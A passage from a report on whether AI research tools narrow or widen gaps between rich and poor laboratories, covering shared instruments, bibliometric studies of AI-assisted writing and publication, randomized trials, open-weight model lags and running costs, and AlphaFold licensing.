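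Scientists have shared synchrotrons for decades. These large ring-shaped accelerators produce very bright X-rays, and no university group could afford one. At the Department of Energy's synchrotrons, scientists from any institution can submit a proposal. Outside experts score the proposals, and the facility schedules the highest-ranked ones. Time is free for scientists who intend to publish their results, while companies that want to keep theirs secret pay the full cost. Protein researchers can often mail in frozen crystals and control the measurement from their own desks, so they don't need a travel budget.

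Cryo-electron microscopes, which produce images of frozen proteins, cost millions of dollars each. In 2018, the National Institutes of Health began funding national centres where researchers could apply to use the microscopes for free. The centres also trained newcomers to prepare samples and process the images, because access to a microscope is of little use without those skills.

Free time on shared instruments doesn't reach everyone equally. Reviewers look for evidence that an experiment will work, and for a synchrotron this may mean crystals that already gave good results on a smaller X-ray machine. A group without that machine will find it harder to write a convincing proposal. It also has to produce the samples with its own staff and money. Research-intensive universities supplied about 71% of the users of American supercomputers, which suggests that well-equipped institutions can get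 most of the time on free shared machines even when anyone may apply.

AI may make the competition for instrument time harder to judge, since agents can write polished proposals in minutes. *Conjecture Machines* says that some people want funders to rely more on applicants' track records, and that the UK's Medical Research Council has brought back interviews. It acknowledges that these changes could favour experienced researchers. A facility that ranked proposals by track record would give most of its robot time to people who had already used robots.

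Shared laboratories could avoid some of this by reserving part of their time for first-time users and allocating it in small amounts, by lottery among the proposals that reviewers consider sound. Ten or twenty samples would often be enough to show whether an idea deserves a full proposal. At Ginkgo's price for the full test, 20 samples for each of 1,000 new groups would cost about $3 million, or 3% of what the NSF has committed to its network.

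## What publication records show about who gains

If AI research tools change the gap between laboratories, the change should eventually show up in the scientific literature. Several teams have therefore searched millions of papers for signs of AI use and compared researchers who use AI with those who don't.

Poorer researchers can adopt an AI tool without writing more papers, and can write more papers without getting more of them accepted by journals or cited. The evidence that disadvantaged researchers are catching up is good for adoption, fairly good for the number of papers, and weak for journal acceptance and citations.

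### Who uses AI to write

Nobody can ask the authors of two million papers whether they used ChatGPT, so researchers look for traces in the text. Words such as "delve" and "pivotal" became much more common after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The usual method compares how often each word appears in human writing from before that date and in text that a language model produced. It then treats newer text as a mixture of the two:

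$$P(w) = (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{human}}(w) + \alpha\,P_{\text{AI}}(w)$$

Here $P(w)$ is the frequency of the word $w$ in the newer text, and $\alpha$ is the share of that text that AI wrote. If "pivotal" appears in 1% of human sentences, 11% of AI sentences and 3% of the sentences in a batch of new papers, $\alpha$ is about 0.2. Real estimates combine many words.

Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Writing is Growing Fastest among Less Established Scientists...*, applied this method to the introductions and discussions of about 2.06 million biomedical papers from 2021 to 2024. After ChatGPT's release, the estimated share of AI-written sentences rose from 3.8% to 19.3% in countries where few people speak English and from 5.7% to 17.1% in English-speaking countries.

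The figures from before ChatGPT are presumably almost all false alarms, so the method is off by several percentage points. Some AI detectors wrongly flag non-native writers, which would have exaggerated the difference, but this method produced more false alarms in English-speaking countries.

The increase was larger outside the world's top 100 universities, among researchers with fewer publications and citations, and among those less than 15 years into their careers. But scientists who had published AI research before 2023 adopted the tools faster, so familiarity with the technology still gave some people an advantage. University rank is also only a rough guide to wealth, since many rich universities are outside the top 100.

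Using AI also seems to change how papers read. *Generative AI as a Linguistic Equalizer in Global Science* (Filimonovic, Rutzer and colleagues, 2025) measured how closely 5.65 million articles from non-English-speaking countries resembled American scientific writing. Papers with signs of AI use moved closer to the American style than other papers did, by 0.15% in 2023 and 0.4% in 2024. The effect was strongest for teams from a single country whose language is very different from English. It was also stronger in lower-impact journals, whose authors may have less access to professional editors.

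These changes are tiny, partly because the papers already closely resembled American ones. The measure also picks up topics, not only style. Life science papers became less similar to American ones in 2023, probably because research on Covid-19 was receding. The direction of the changes fits the idea that AI does some of the work of a language editor, but writing that is more like that of American papers doesn't make the science better.

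### Who writes more papers

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) report the largest gains in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, published in *Nature*. (This is not the Hao whose team counted GPUs in papers.) They analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They used a language model to identify papers that used AI as a research method from their titles and abstracts. It scored 0.875 against expert labels on a measure that accounts for both missed papers and false alarms, where 1 is perfect.

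Only 0.75% of the papers used AI. Scientists who used it published 3.02 times more papers a year and received 4.84 times more citations than those who didn't.

Part of this difference would probably appear even if AI had no effect on output. Scientists count as AI users if at least one of their papers used AI, so those who publish more have more chances to be counted. Suppose every paper has the same 0.75% chance of using AI. A scientist with 5 papers then has a 4% chance of counting as an AI user, and one with 50 papers has a 31% chance. In a field with equal numbers of both, the AI users would average 45 papers and the others 24, even though AI did not make anyone more productive.

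Hao and colleagues also compared scientists whose early careers were similar and still found the advantage, so talent or a good start is less likely to explain all of it. But an ambitious chemist with a data engineer in the next office is more likely both to try machine learning and to publish a lot, and an early publication record doesn't show whether the chemist had that help. Hao and colleagues say that they can't fully establish cause and effect. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* has the same problem, since elite institutions may adopt new technology earlier.

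#### Before and after

A better comparison follows the same people over time. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, did this with 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. The preprints came from the archives arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social science and law).

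Kusumegi and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 to learn what AI-assisted abstracts look like. They dated each author's adoption of AI from the first manuscript that passed a detection threshold, then compared the author's monthly output before and after with that of similar authors who hadn't adopted it. They left out papers on AI because that field was growing fast for other reasons.

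| Group | arXiv | bioRxiv | SSRN |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adopters | +36.2% | +52.9% | +59.8% |
| Asian names, institutions in Asia | +43.0% | +89.3% | +88.9% |
| Caucasian names, institutions in English-speaking countries | +23.7% | in between | +46.2% |

The software inferred each author's background from names and affiliations, which is a crude method. For example, it classifies a Korean-American born in Ohio as having an Asian name. Even so, the people most likely to find writing in English slow gained the most.

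These gains narrow the relative gap more than the absolute one. Suppose a researcher in Seoul posted 2 papers a year on SSRN and one in Boston posted 4. With the gains in the table, they would post 3.8 and 5.8. The ratio falls from 2 to about 1.5, but the difference stays at about two papers.

The design still has weak points. An author's adoption date is always a month in which the author submitted something, so it tends to fall in a busy period. Kusumegi and colleagues judged individual manuscripts by their abstracts, while Liu and colleagues excluded abstracts as too short to give stable estimates for single papers. The true effect is probably larger than the estimate if the method mislabels authors at random, but smaller if it mislabels prolific authors more often.

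#### Published articles

Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch (2026), in *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance*, counted peer-reviewed articles. Preprints are easy to post, so a rise in their number could simply mean more weak papers. The study followed 107,418 researchers in economics, psychology and other social sciences from 2019 to 2025. From 65 words that earlier research had linked to AI, it kept the 12 whose use had at least tripled between 2021 and 2025. Researchers counted as AI-assisted writers if these words became more common in their titles and abstracts after ChatGPT's release. Each was matched with a researcher who had a similar publication record, career length, field and linguistic background but didn't show this change.

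AI-assisted writers published 19% more than matched researchers in 2023, 42% more in 2024 and 72% more in 2025. Other reasonable definitions of an AI-assisted writer gave gains of 52% to 88% for 2025. The average researcher published 0.64 articles in 2022, so a gain of 72% means about one extra article every two years. Gains were largest among researchers in the first seven years of their careers and those in countries whose languages differ most from English. Women and men gained about equally, although an earlier study by Tang and colleagues (2025) found faster growth among men.

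The 72% is probably still too high. Most of these researchers publish rarely, so many had never used any of the 12 words before ChatGPT. One "delve" in any later abstract was enough for them to be counted as AI-assisted writers, and each additional article gave them another chance to be counted.

Competition for journal space also affects the estimate. Suppose a journal prints 20 papers a year, 10 by AI users and 10 by others. If AI users go up to 12, the others fall to 8, so AI users publish 50% more than the others but only 20% more than before. Many journals can expand, so competition won't explain most of the gain, but it matters for inequality because the losers would include poorer researchers who haven't adopted the tools.

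Liu and colleagues found only a modest link between more AI writing and more papers in biomedicine. Biologists spend much of a project at the bench, and a language model can't shorten that part. Liu and colleagues also found that the productivity gap between English-speaking and other countries was smaller among heavier users.

### Whether journals accept the papers

Extra articles help a career more if they appear in good journals. Filimonovic and colleagues ranked journals by their 2019 prestige, so a journal's later rise or fall couldn't affect the result. By 2025, AI-assisted writers published 81% more papers in the top 5% of journals than their matches did, and 71% more elsewhere. The average prestige of their journals rose by only about 1%.

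The best journal each author published in during a year improved by 5%, and the worst declined by about 3%. Some of this happens automatically when people publish more. Someone who rolls a die twice can expect a best roll of about 4.5 and a worst roll of about 2.5. With four rolls, the best rises to about 5.2 and the worst falls to about 1.8, although the average stays at 3.5. When Filimonovic and colleagues held the number of papers constant, most of the decline in the worst journal disappeared, but the best journal was still 2.8% higher.

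AI-assisted writers don't seem to have published large numbers of bad papers in bad journals, at least in the social sciences, but the gain in prestige is small. Filimonovic and colleagues also cite Bao and colleagues (2025), who found that preprints written with ChatGPT got more views and downloads but weren't published in better journals or cited more often.

#### When good prose stops meaning much

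Reviewers have long taken careful writing as a sign of careful work. To test whether this still holds, Kusumegi and colleagues scored the complexity of each preprint's language, using sentence length and syllables per word, and checked whether a peer-reviewed journal or conference had published it by June 2024. More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI use, but with a lower chance among AI-assisted papers.

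They found the same reversal in the review scores of 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, so the reversal doesn't depend on how quickly journals publish. The likely reason is that anyone can now use AI to present a weak idea in polished prose.

Kusumegi and colleagues warn that if fluent writing no longer impresses editors and reviewers, they may rely more on "author pedigree and institutional affiliation". This would hurt the people AI helps most. For example, a good chemist at a little-known university in Vietnam used to be marked down for awkward English. AI lets her write fluently, but if reviewers judge her by her university instead, she is still at a disadvantage.

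Kusumegi and colleagues didn't test the prediction that prestige is replacing prose as a signal of quality, though the case of Lord Rayleigh's rejected paper makes it easy to believe. One could test it by comparing journals that hide authors' names from reviewers with journals that don't. If the prediction is right, little-known universities should have lost ground since 2022 mainly at the journals that show names.

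### Who gets cited

Hao and colleagues found that AI papers received almost twice as many citations a year as other papers and appeared more often in the most prestigious quarter of journals. Citations to AI papers were also more concentrated. About 22% of the papers received 80% of the citations, and the Gini coefficient was 0.754, compared with 0.690 for other papers.

This Gini coefficient compares papers, and any laboratory can have some famous papers and some ignored ones, so it doesn't show that AI concentrates science in a few rich laboratories. The following example has four laboratories with four papers each. In both cases, four papers receive 40 citations each and the other twelve receive none.

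| | Citations of each laboratory's papers | Gini across papers | Gini across laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every laboratory has one hit | 40, 0, 0, 0 in all four | 0.75 | 0 |
| One laboratory has all the hits | 40, 40, 40, 40 in one, all zeros in the rest | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The higher figure for AI papers fits either case. Finding out which is closer to the truth would require comparing laboratories' total citations over time.

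*Translating AI into scientific impact* (2026) compares institutions. Papers that cite AI research generally receive more citations themselves, and the proportional benefit is largest at institutions with a moderate level of AI expertise. This resembles the BITNET result, where mid-ranked universities gained most. Leading AI institutions benefit in another way. Other scientists more often cite their papers instead of the AI work those papers drew on, so these well-known institutions get part of the credit for methods that others invented.

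AI could also spread attention more widely if it helps people find obscure papers. In February 2023, Microsoft added an AI chatbot to its search engine, Bing. Kusumegi and colleagues compared the arXiv documents that people reached through Bing and through Google before and after that date. Bing users began to open books 26% more often, and the papers they opened were slightly newer and had fewer citations. Authors who adopted AI for writing also began to cite somewhat newer work, but the work they cited was no more famous.

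Having more readers is good for little-known laboratories, but it is only a start. Authors in the global South, for example, have gained only a little visibility since they began using AI writing tools.

### Smaller teams and data-rich topics

AI papers had smaller teams in Hao and colleagues' data. They averaged 1.99 junior scientists, meaning people who had not yet led a project, compared with 2.89 on other papers. The number of established scientists differed less, averaging 3.58 on AI papers and 4.01 on others.

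If AI replaced junior staff, it would weaken elite universities' staffing advantage, but the comparison doesn't show that anybody was replaced. The most common AI methods in the data include older techniques such as support vector machines, which sort data into categories. Running one of these on existing measurements takes fewer people than growing cells for two years. Hao and colleagues also found that junior scientists who used AI began leading projects about 1.4 years sooner than others, though people who were already doing well may have been more likely to use it.

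Team size also declined in the journal *PLOS ONE*, which publishes work from nearly all fields. *Changes in Manuscript Length, Research Team Size, and International Collaboration* (Ben-Zion, Cohen and Davidovitch, 2026) covers all 109,393 research articles the journal published from 2019 to 2025. Teams whose first author worked in an English-speaking country averaged 6.61 members in both 2022 and 2025, while teams whose first author worked elsewhere shrank from an average of 6.54 to 6.06. The share of papers from this second group with a coauthor in an English-speaking country fell from 17.8% in 2019 to 12.2% in 2025. The second group's articles also grew longer, and the gap in length between the two groups narrowed by 39%.

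One explanation for the decline in English-speaking coauthors is that researchers used to invite them partly to fix the language, and ChatGPT now does that. But Ben-Zion and colleagues have no direct measure of AI use, and political tension between the United States and China has also reduced joint work. That tension can't fully explain the decline, which occurred in every region. Average team size may have fallen partly because the mix of authors changed. Judging by the article counts for each region, Asia's share of the papers led from non-English-speaking countries rose from 51% in 2022 to 65% in 2025. If Asian teams are smaller, this shift alone would lower the average.

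Filimonovic and colleagues found that social scientists who wrote with AI had 17% more coauthors in 2025 than matched researchers who did not, but they also had far more papers, including 36% more solo papers. They may therefore have more collaborators overall but fewer on each paper. Losing a coauthor in London could hurt a researcher in a poor country even if the English is just as good, because that coauthor may also have known which editor would like the paper or had access to an instrument.

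#### The pull of data

Hao and colleagues also found that AI draws scientists towards the same subjects. They mapped papers so that those on similar topics lay close together, then measured how far batches of AI papers and batches of other papers spread out. The AI batches spread out about 4.6% less, and this narrowing appeared in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. The amount of available data seemed to be a major reason, while a topic's popularity, earlier impact and funding priority were almost unrelated to the narrowing.

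A small average difference like this can still matter a lot to the people left out. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* argues that researchers with data-poor questions fall further behind, and that many of them work on local problems in lower-income countries. Someone studying a fungus that attacks one region's banana crop, for example, has few images to train a model on. The review also reports that adoption in 2024 was 34% in linguistics and 18% in computer science, but between 1% and 3% in most other fields. If funders reward fields for publishing more, money could move towards subjects that suit AI, regardless of who works on them.

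### The paper that MIT disowned

Until May 2025, a working paper by an MIT doctoral student in economics seemed to be strong evidence that AI helps the best researchers most. The paper, posted in November 2024, described an AI tool at an American company with more than 1,000 researchers. According to The Decoder, it claimed that scientists who used the tool discovered 44% more new materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product innovations. It also claimed that the top scientists nearly doubled their output while the bottom third gained little, because the best scientists could tell which of the AI's suggestions were worth testing.

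MIT reviewed the paper after receiving allegations about it, according to the university's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025). MIT then announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked arXiv to mark the paper as withdrawn. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two MIT economists thanked in a footnote to the paper, said nobody should rely on its findings. They made this public because the paper was influencing debates about AI and science even though no journal had published it.

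The claim that top scientists gain most was plausible, which probably helped it spread. Good judgment may well make an AI tool more valuable, as Eads and Dokshin argue about social science, but the disowned paper is not evidence for or against that. Any article or report from before May 2025 that makes the claim is worth checking to see whether it relies on that paper.

Most of the better evidence suggests that less established researchers gain more, at least proportionally. But this evidence mostly covers writing, the task where weaker researchers have the most to gain from help. Nobody has comparable data on who gains most from tools that suggest materials or drugs.

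### Data from before agents

Nearly all these figures also describe an earlier generation of tools. Kusumegi and colleagues' data end in June 2024, and they trained their software to recognise GPT-3.5. Most of the AI papers in Hao and colleagues' study use even older methods. Even the 2025 articles that Filimonovic and colleagues counted must often have started as manuscripts written a year or more earlier.

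Scientists now give AI tools much longer tasks than before. OpenAI reported that in June and July 2026, tasks that would take a person four hours or more made up nearly 7% of requests from the 20% of researchers who used its tools most in each field, compared with 3.5% of requests from other researchers.

Researchers who struggled with English caught up using cheap chat assistants. The same may not happen with agents, because laboratories with larger budgets can pay for more agent work.

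### Experiments with chance

Randomly assigning access to AI is the surest way to tell whether it caused a difference. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, using 31,020 preprints posted on arXiv in the first half of 2024. They picked half at random, emailed AI-generated comments to those preprints' authors, and did not contact the rest.

Authors who received comments posted 12.55% more revisions over the next month. This was about one extra revision for every 200 papers, because few people revise a preprint in any given month. Authors outside English-speaking countries revised about 20% more, as did those with weaker citation records and those early in their careers. The effects for English-speaking, better-known and more senior authors were too small to distinguish from zero.

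Because assignment was random, ambition or a rich department can't explain the difference. But Wang and colleagues sent the control group no email, so some authors may have revised because a message reminded them of their paper. They think this is unlikely to be the main cause, since the revisions tended to change content more than grammar. Revising a paper also doesn't mean it will be published or cited.

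A longer trial by economists at KU Leuven and the London School of Economics, registered as *Evaluating an AI-Powered Research Development Tool for Academic Productivity and Well-being* (AEA RCT Registry, 2026), runs until June 2028. It randomly assigns doctoral students and junior female economists to a specialised AI research tool or to feedback from a general-purpose AI, and will count their papers and coauthors over two years. Because both groups get AI, the trial can test whether a better tool helps, but not what happens to researchers without AI. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Research Productivity*, Huang, Long and Pi (2025) planned a shorter trial that sorts participants by skill beforehand to see whether weaker or stronger researchers gain more from help with writing.

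#### How to learn from a lottery

OpenAI created a larger experiment, almost by accident, when it used a lottery to allocate its first 10,000 free accounts among 13,000 applications. *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026), a University of Oklahoma letter to staff, says applicants needed a recent paper on arXiv, bioRxiv or ChemRxiv. Both winners and losers therefore have a public record, so anyone with the two lists of names could compare what they posted afterwards.

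Chance makes the two groups similar on average in talent, money and ambition. If winners later post more preprints, the free account is the likely cause. Some losers will buy the same plan themselves, though, which shrinks the difference. To find the effect of actually using the tool, one divides by the difference in use:

$$\text{effect of use} = \frac{\bar{Y}_{\text{won}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{lost}}}{D_{\text{won}} - D_{\text{lost}}}$$

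Here $\bar{Y}$ is the average number of preprints a year in each group, and $D$ is the share of the group that uses the plan. The following figures are invented and assume that the plan adds 0.6 preprints a year for anyone who uses it.

| | Rich universities | Poor universities |
|---|---|---|
| Winners who use the plan | 90% | 90% |
| Losers who use the plan anyway | 70% | 10% |
| Extra preprints from winning | 0.12 | 0.48 |
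| Extra preprints from using the plan | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The third row shows how free access changes the gap, and the fourth shows whether some researchers benefit more from the tool than others. In this example, free accounts would narrow the gap considerably, even though the tool helps everyone equally. If using the tool helped researchers at rich universities more, free accounts for everyone could still leave the gap wider than before.

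The lottery is large enough to measure the average effect but probably not the difference between rich and poor. Suppose each winning application fills five places, so there are 2,000 winners and 11,000 losers. If yearly preprint counts have a standard deviation of 3, the comparison would reliably detect an average effect of about 0.2 preprints. If a quarter of the applicants worked at poor universities, the effect of winning would have to differ between the two groups by almost 0.5 preprints to be reliably detected. The difference in the table is 0.36, so a study could easily miss it. Citations or grants might show more, but they take years to arrive.

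Timing also complicates the comparison, because applicants who lost the lottery stayed eligible for later rounds and many may have free accounts by now. Comparing only the first few months would be cleanest, but few projects go from idea to preprint that fast. The lottery also provides no evidence about people who could not apply, such as most staff at teaching colleges, or about sociologists and historians, whose fields aren't listed on the programme's help page, OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*.

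OpenAI is in the best position to do the study. According to its help page, the company may combine application data with public data to study how people use ChatGPT, and will publish only aggregate results. Outside researchers would also need the names of applicants who lost the lottery, or a trusted body that could match both lists with publication records. It would be worth arranging this before the next round and returning to a lottery for at least some of the places. The first come, first served rule used since November doesn't allow such a comparison, because early and late applicants differ in ways that statistical adjustment can't fully correct.

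## Open models and open software

A laboratory that can't afford a company's model, or loses access to it, can sometimes download another. In June 2026, while a US government order kept Anthropic's newest models offline, the Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of its GLM-5.2 model. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 could match Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at agent work.

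How much an open model or program helps a poor laboratory depends on what the developer released, the terms of release, and whether the laboratory has a machine that can run it.

### What a developer can open

Developers use the word "open" for quite different releases. Downloading a model means downloading its weights, or parameters. A developer can also publish the code and the training data. The licence determines what people may do with the released material.

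| What the developer releases | What a poor laboratory can do with it |
|---|---|
| Weights, with code to run them | Run the model without a vendor, keep patients' data on its own machines, fine-tune the model, look inside it, and use the same version for years |
| Training code | Change the design or retrain on other data, if it has the compute |
| Training data | Check which subjects and languages are missing, and whether a test question was in the data |
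| A permissive licence | Share an adapted version, work with a company, or sell the result |

The hospital group that couldn't accept Anthropic's 30-day storage of its queries needs only an open model's weights and a suitable machine. Fine-tuning matters most to people whose problems no company works on. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a broadcaster in northern New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. It also describes a model small enough to run on a phone, which farmers in East Africa use to diagnose disease in cassava leaves without a signal.

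Few developers release every component of their models. RedMonk (2026), an analyst firm, counts a model as fully open if it has a recognised open-source licence, such as MIT or Apache. Mozilla uses the Open Source Initiative's stricter definition, which also requires a description of the training data, and found that none of 16 notable open models met that requirement. A Swiss public consortium did release the weights, data and training code of its national model.

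The lack of training data rarely disrupts a small group's daily work, since the group couldn't afford to retrain a large model anyway. Licences cause more trouble, as the history of AlphaFold shows.

### AlphaFold 2 and its free database

Every two years, research groups compete to predict protein structures that experimenters have solved but not yet published. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won by a wide margin, and many of its predictions were about as accurate as experimental results.

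Google DeepMind published the method and code for AlphaFold 2 in July 2021. It also released the weights, at first only for non-commercial use and from early 2022 for any use. But running the program still required a good GPU and more than two terabytes of reference data, including the large collections of protein sequences that it searches for relatives of the protein whose structure it is predicting.

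Work by others removed most of this obstacle. Google DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute ran the program and put the predictions online, about 350,000 at first and more than 200 million a year later. An independent team built ColabFold, which does the search on a shared server and the prediction in a free Google notebook. Its search was 40 to 60 times faster than the original, and a machine with one GPU could predict close to 1,000 structures a day. At that rate, the machine would need about 550 years to predict all the structures in the database.

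The database helped the poorest groups more than the weights did, because looking up a structure takes only an internet connection. It doesn't help with newly designed proteins or with most questions about how two proteins fit together. For those, a group needs the weights, which ColabFold made usable for people without a GPU.

Google DeepMind did not release AlphaFold 2's training code. AlQuraishi's group at Columbia therefore wrote its own version, OpenFold, trained it from scratch and matched AlphaFold 2's accuracy. This took expertise and compute that few groups have. But once OpenFold existed, others could retrain it for their own purposes, and the drug companies that pooled their private structures built on its successor.

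### AlphaFold 3 and its copies

AlphaFold 3 appeared in *Nature* in May 2024. It predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and small molecules, which makes it much more useful for designing drugs. This time Google DeepMind published no code. Researchers could use a free website, but only for non-commercial work, with a limit of 10 predictions a day at first and a short list of small molecules, so chemists couldn't test new ones there. Hundreds of scientists signed a letter of protest, since journals normally expect authors to share their code.

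In November 2024, the company released the code and offered the weights to academics who applied for them, still for non-commercial use only. Its terms also forbid using the predictions to train similar models.

These rules were the same for a professor in Nairobi as for one at Harvard, but a group with its own GPUs could now run unlimited predictions on any molecules, while a group without GPUs was still limited to the website. The ban on commercial use mostly hurt start-ups and academics who work with companies.

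The restrictions soon had little practical effect, because others copied the system. Within about six months of the paper, the start-up Chai Discovery, the Chinese companies Baidu and ByteDance, and a team at MIT released similar models. The MIT team's Boltz-1 came with weights, training code and a licence that allowed commercial use. Boltz-2 followed in 2025 and also predicts how strongly a molecule binds.

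None of these teams was poor, but a single rich team can supply everybody else by releasing its model under a permissive licence. The teams could work so quickly because the AlphaFold 3 paper described the method in detail and the main training data, the Protein Data Bank, were public.

In 2026, the best systems are closed again, and they will be harder to copy. Only members can use the model shared by five drug companies, and Isomorphic Labs hasn't published the method behind its own system. An open team would need private data to match the first and a new idea to match the second, so catching up will probably take longer than six months.

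### Who used AlphaFold

Google DeepMind counts more than three million AlphaFold users in over 190 countries, more than a million of them in low- and middle-income countries. But that group included China, India and Brazil, which have many well-equipped laboratories, so the figure is weak evidence of use in the poorest countries. It also counts visits to a free service, not what users achieved with it.

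Google DeepMind cites an analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab, which studies innovation policy, showing that researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new experimental protein structures than comparable researchers who didn't. Some of this difference may reflect who adopts new tools early. Counting submitted structures also favours rich groups, because solving a structure by experiment takes crystals and X-rays or an expensive microscope. The count would miss researchers who use a prediction to choose a mutation to test but never submit a structure.

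There is good evidence that AlphaFold reached poorer laboratories, but little about how much they gained compared with rich ones. A useful study would take proteins that matter mainly in poor countries, such as those of the parasites that cause sleeping sickness, and check whether local groups published more about them after the AlphaFold database added their structures.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that biologists now acknowledge using language models almost as often as specialised AI tools like AlphaFold. Open language models trail closed ones by a few months.

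### How far behind the open models are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured in days how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Fable 5.2, scored 368.

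The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By the same method, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release and Llama 3.1 405B was 71.

Other measurements give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI, which combines many tests into its own index, found an average lag of four months from January 2026, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla looked at the length of the tasks that models can complete. Closed models could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open ones, and the length that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so the lag in months is

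$$5.5 \times \log_2 1.74 \approx 4.4$$

Open models are further behind in cybersecurity. Barry estimates a lag of 6 to 7 months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of 4 to 7 months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

Public tests may overstate how good open models are. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with secret questions. Developers may tune their models to the public tests, or the questions may have ended up in the training data. A scientist's own problem is more like a secret test, so the longer lag is probably the better guide for research.

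For most research, being even eight months behind is a small handicap. A group using Kimi K3.1 Pro in December had roughly what the richest customers could buy at the start of September, and most laboratories' projects run for years. Mozilla thinks either open or closed models will do for tasks that take less than eight hours. The handicap is larger for work that has only just become possible. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, points out that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, so open ones are always catching up. Raschka's comparison also leaves out unreleased models, such as the one that wrote OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts.

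### What it costs to run a large model

Downloading a model is free, but running it takes GPUs, and the main constraint is memory because the weights have to fit on them. Large models now usually activate only some of their parameters for each token. Ergo, for example, uses 55 billion of its 1.1 trillion, which makes it fast. But it uses different parameters for different tokens, so all 1.1 trillion have to stay in memory.

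Most models store each parameter in 16 bits. Users can round the parameters to 4 bits, which cuts the memory to a quarter and usually makes the answers slightly worse. If $N$ is the number of parameters in billions and $b$ is the number of bits, the weights take up $N \times b/8$ gigabytes. The model also needs room for the text it is working on, here assumed to be another 15%. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes, so

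$$\text{GPUs} = \frac{1.15 \times N \times b / 8}{80}$$

rounded up. The table uses 4 bits and assumes that an H100 rents for 3 dollars an hour.

| Model | Parameters | Memory at 4 bits, with working space | H100s | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 18 GB | 1 | $3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 135 GB | 2 | $6 |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 633 GB | 8 | $24 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,610 GB | 21 | $63 |

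The smallest model would fit on a 24-gigabyte gaming card. The two largest wouldn't fit on the four GPUs that a typical academic group can use, even after rounding. Providers often rent H100s in servers of eight, so Kimi K3 would take three servers, at a total of 72 dollars an hour.

The alternative is to pay by the token, and many companies host open models and sell access to them this way. Mozilla found that one open model scored two points below Fable 5 on a general index at 30% of the price. The 100-step agent run described earlier costs $10.36 on Fable 5.2 and would cost about $3.11 at 30% of that price.

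Suppose that a rented server with eight H100s runs Ergo and can finish 12 of these runs an hour, working on several at once. (The real number depends a great deal on the software and on how long each agent's history gets.) Here is what 1,000 runs a year would cost, about as many as a group of five might want:

| How the group runs its agents | Cost of 1,000 runs |
|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, by the token | $10,360 |
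| Open model hosted by a company, by the token | $3,110 |
| Own server, rented all year | $210,240 |
| Own server, rented for 2,000 working hours | $48,000 |
| Own server, rented for the 83 hours it is fully busy | $2,000 |

A rented server is cheaper than Fable 5.2 once it handles more than 2.3 runs an hour, or 19% of its capacity. To be cheaper than the hosted open model, it has to handle 7.7 an hour, or 64%. A group that rents by the hour and saves up its work for a few busy days can reach that rate. The historian with 50,000 letters could do so easily, and she could probably use one of the small models. A group that wants an agent always available can't, because it also pays for the hours when the server is idle.

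If groups shared a server rented for the whole year, it would cost the same as Fable 5.2 at about 20,300 runs, or 20 groups of this size, and the same as the hosted open model at about 68 groups. A university could bring together 20 groups, and a national computing centre could bring together 68.

These figures leave out the cost of the person who installs the model and fixes it when it breaks, which makes paying by the token look even better for a small group. According to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the price of a given level of AI performance is also falling faster than that of any earlier transformative technology. If this trend continues, a group that buys a server to save money over five years will save less than current prices suggest.

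For most poor laboratories, the main financial benefit of open weights is that many companies can host the same model, so they have to compete on price. Running a model in-house makes sense for confidential data, bulk jobs, and fine-tuned models that no company hosts, and as a backup.

### The mice that DuPont controlled

AI models are too recent to show what openness does over ten years, but the genetically engineered DuPont mice mentioned earlier gave economists an unusually clean test of its effects.

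In the 1990s, researchers could engineer mice in several ways. The knock-out method deletes a gene, the Onco method adds a gene that makes mice prone to cancer or another disease, and the Cre-lox method turns off a gene in one tissue only. All three methods were patented. The University of Utah never enforced its patent on knock-out mice, and the Jackson Laboratory, a non-profit in Maine, supplied them at roughly the cost of breeding them.

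DuPont controlled the other two patents. Its licence required researchers to report their progress every year, restricted them from sharing mice with colleagues, and gave DuPont a share of any commercial product that came out of the work. Few universities signed. Researchers without a licence could borrow mice informally and risk a lawsuit, or spend at least 18 months making a new mouse.

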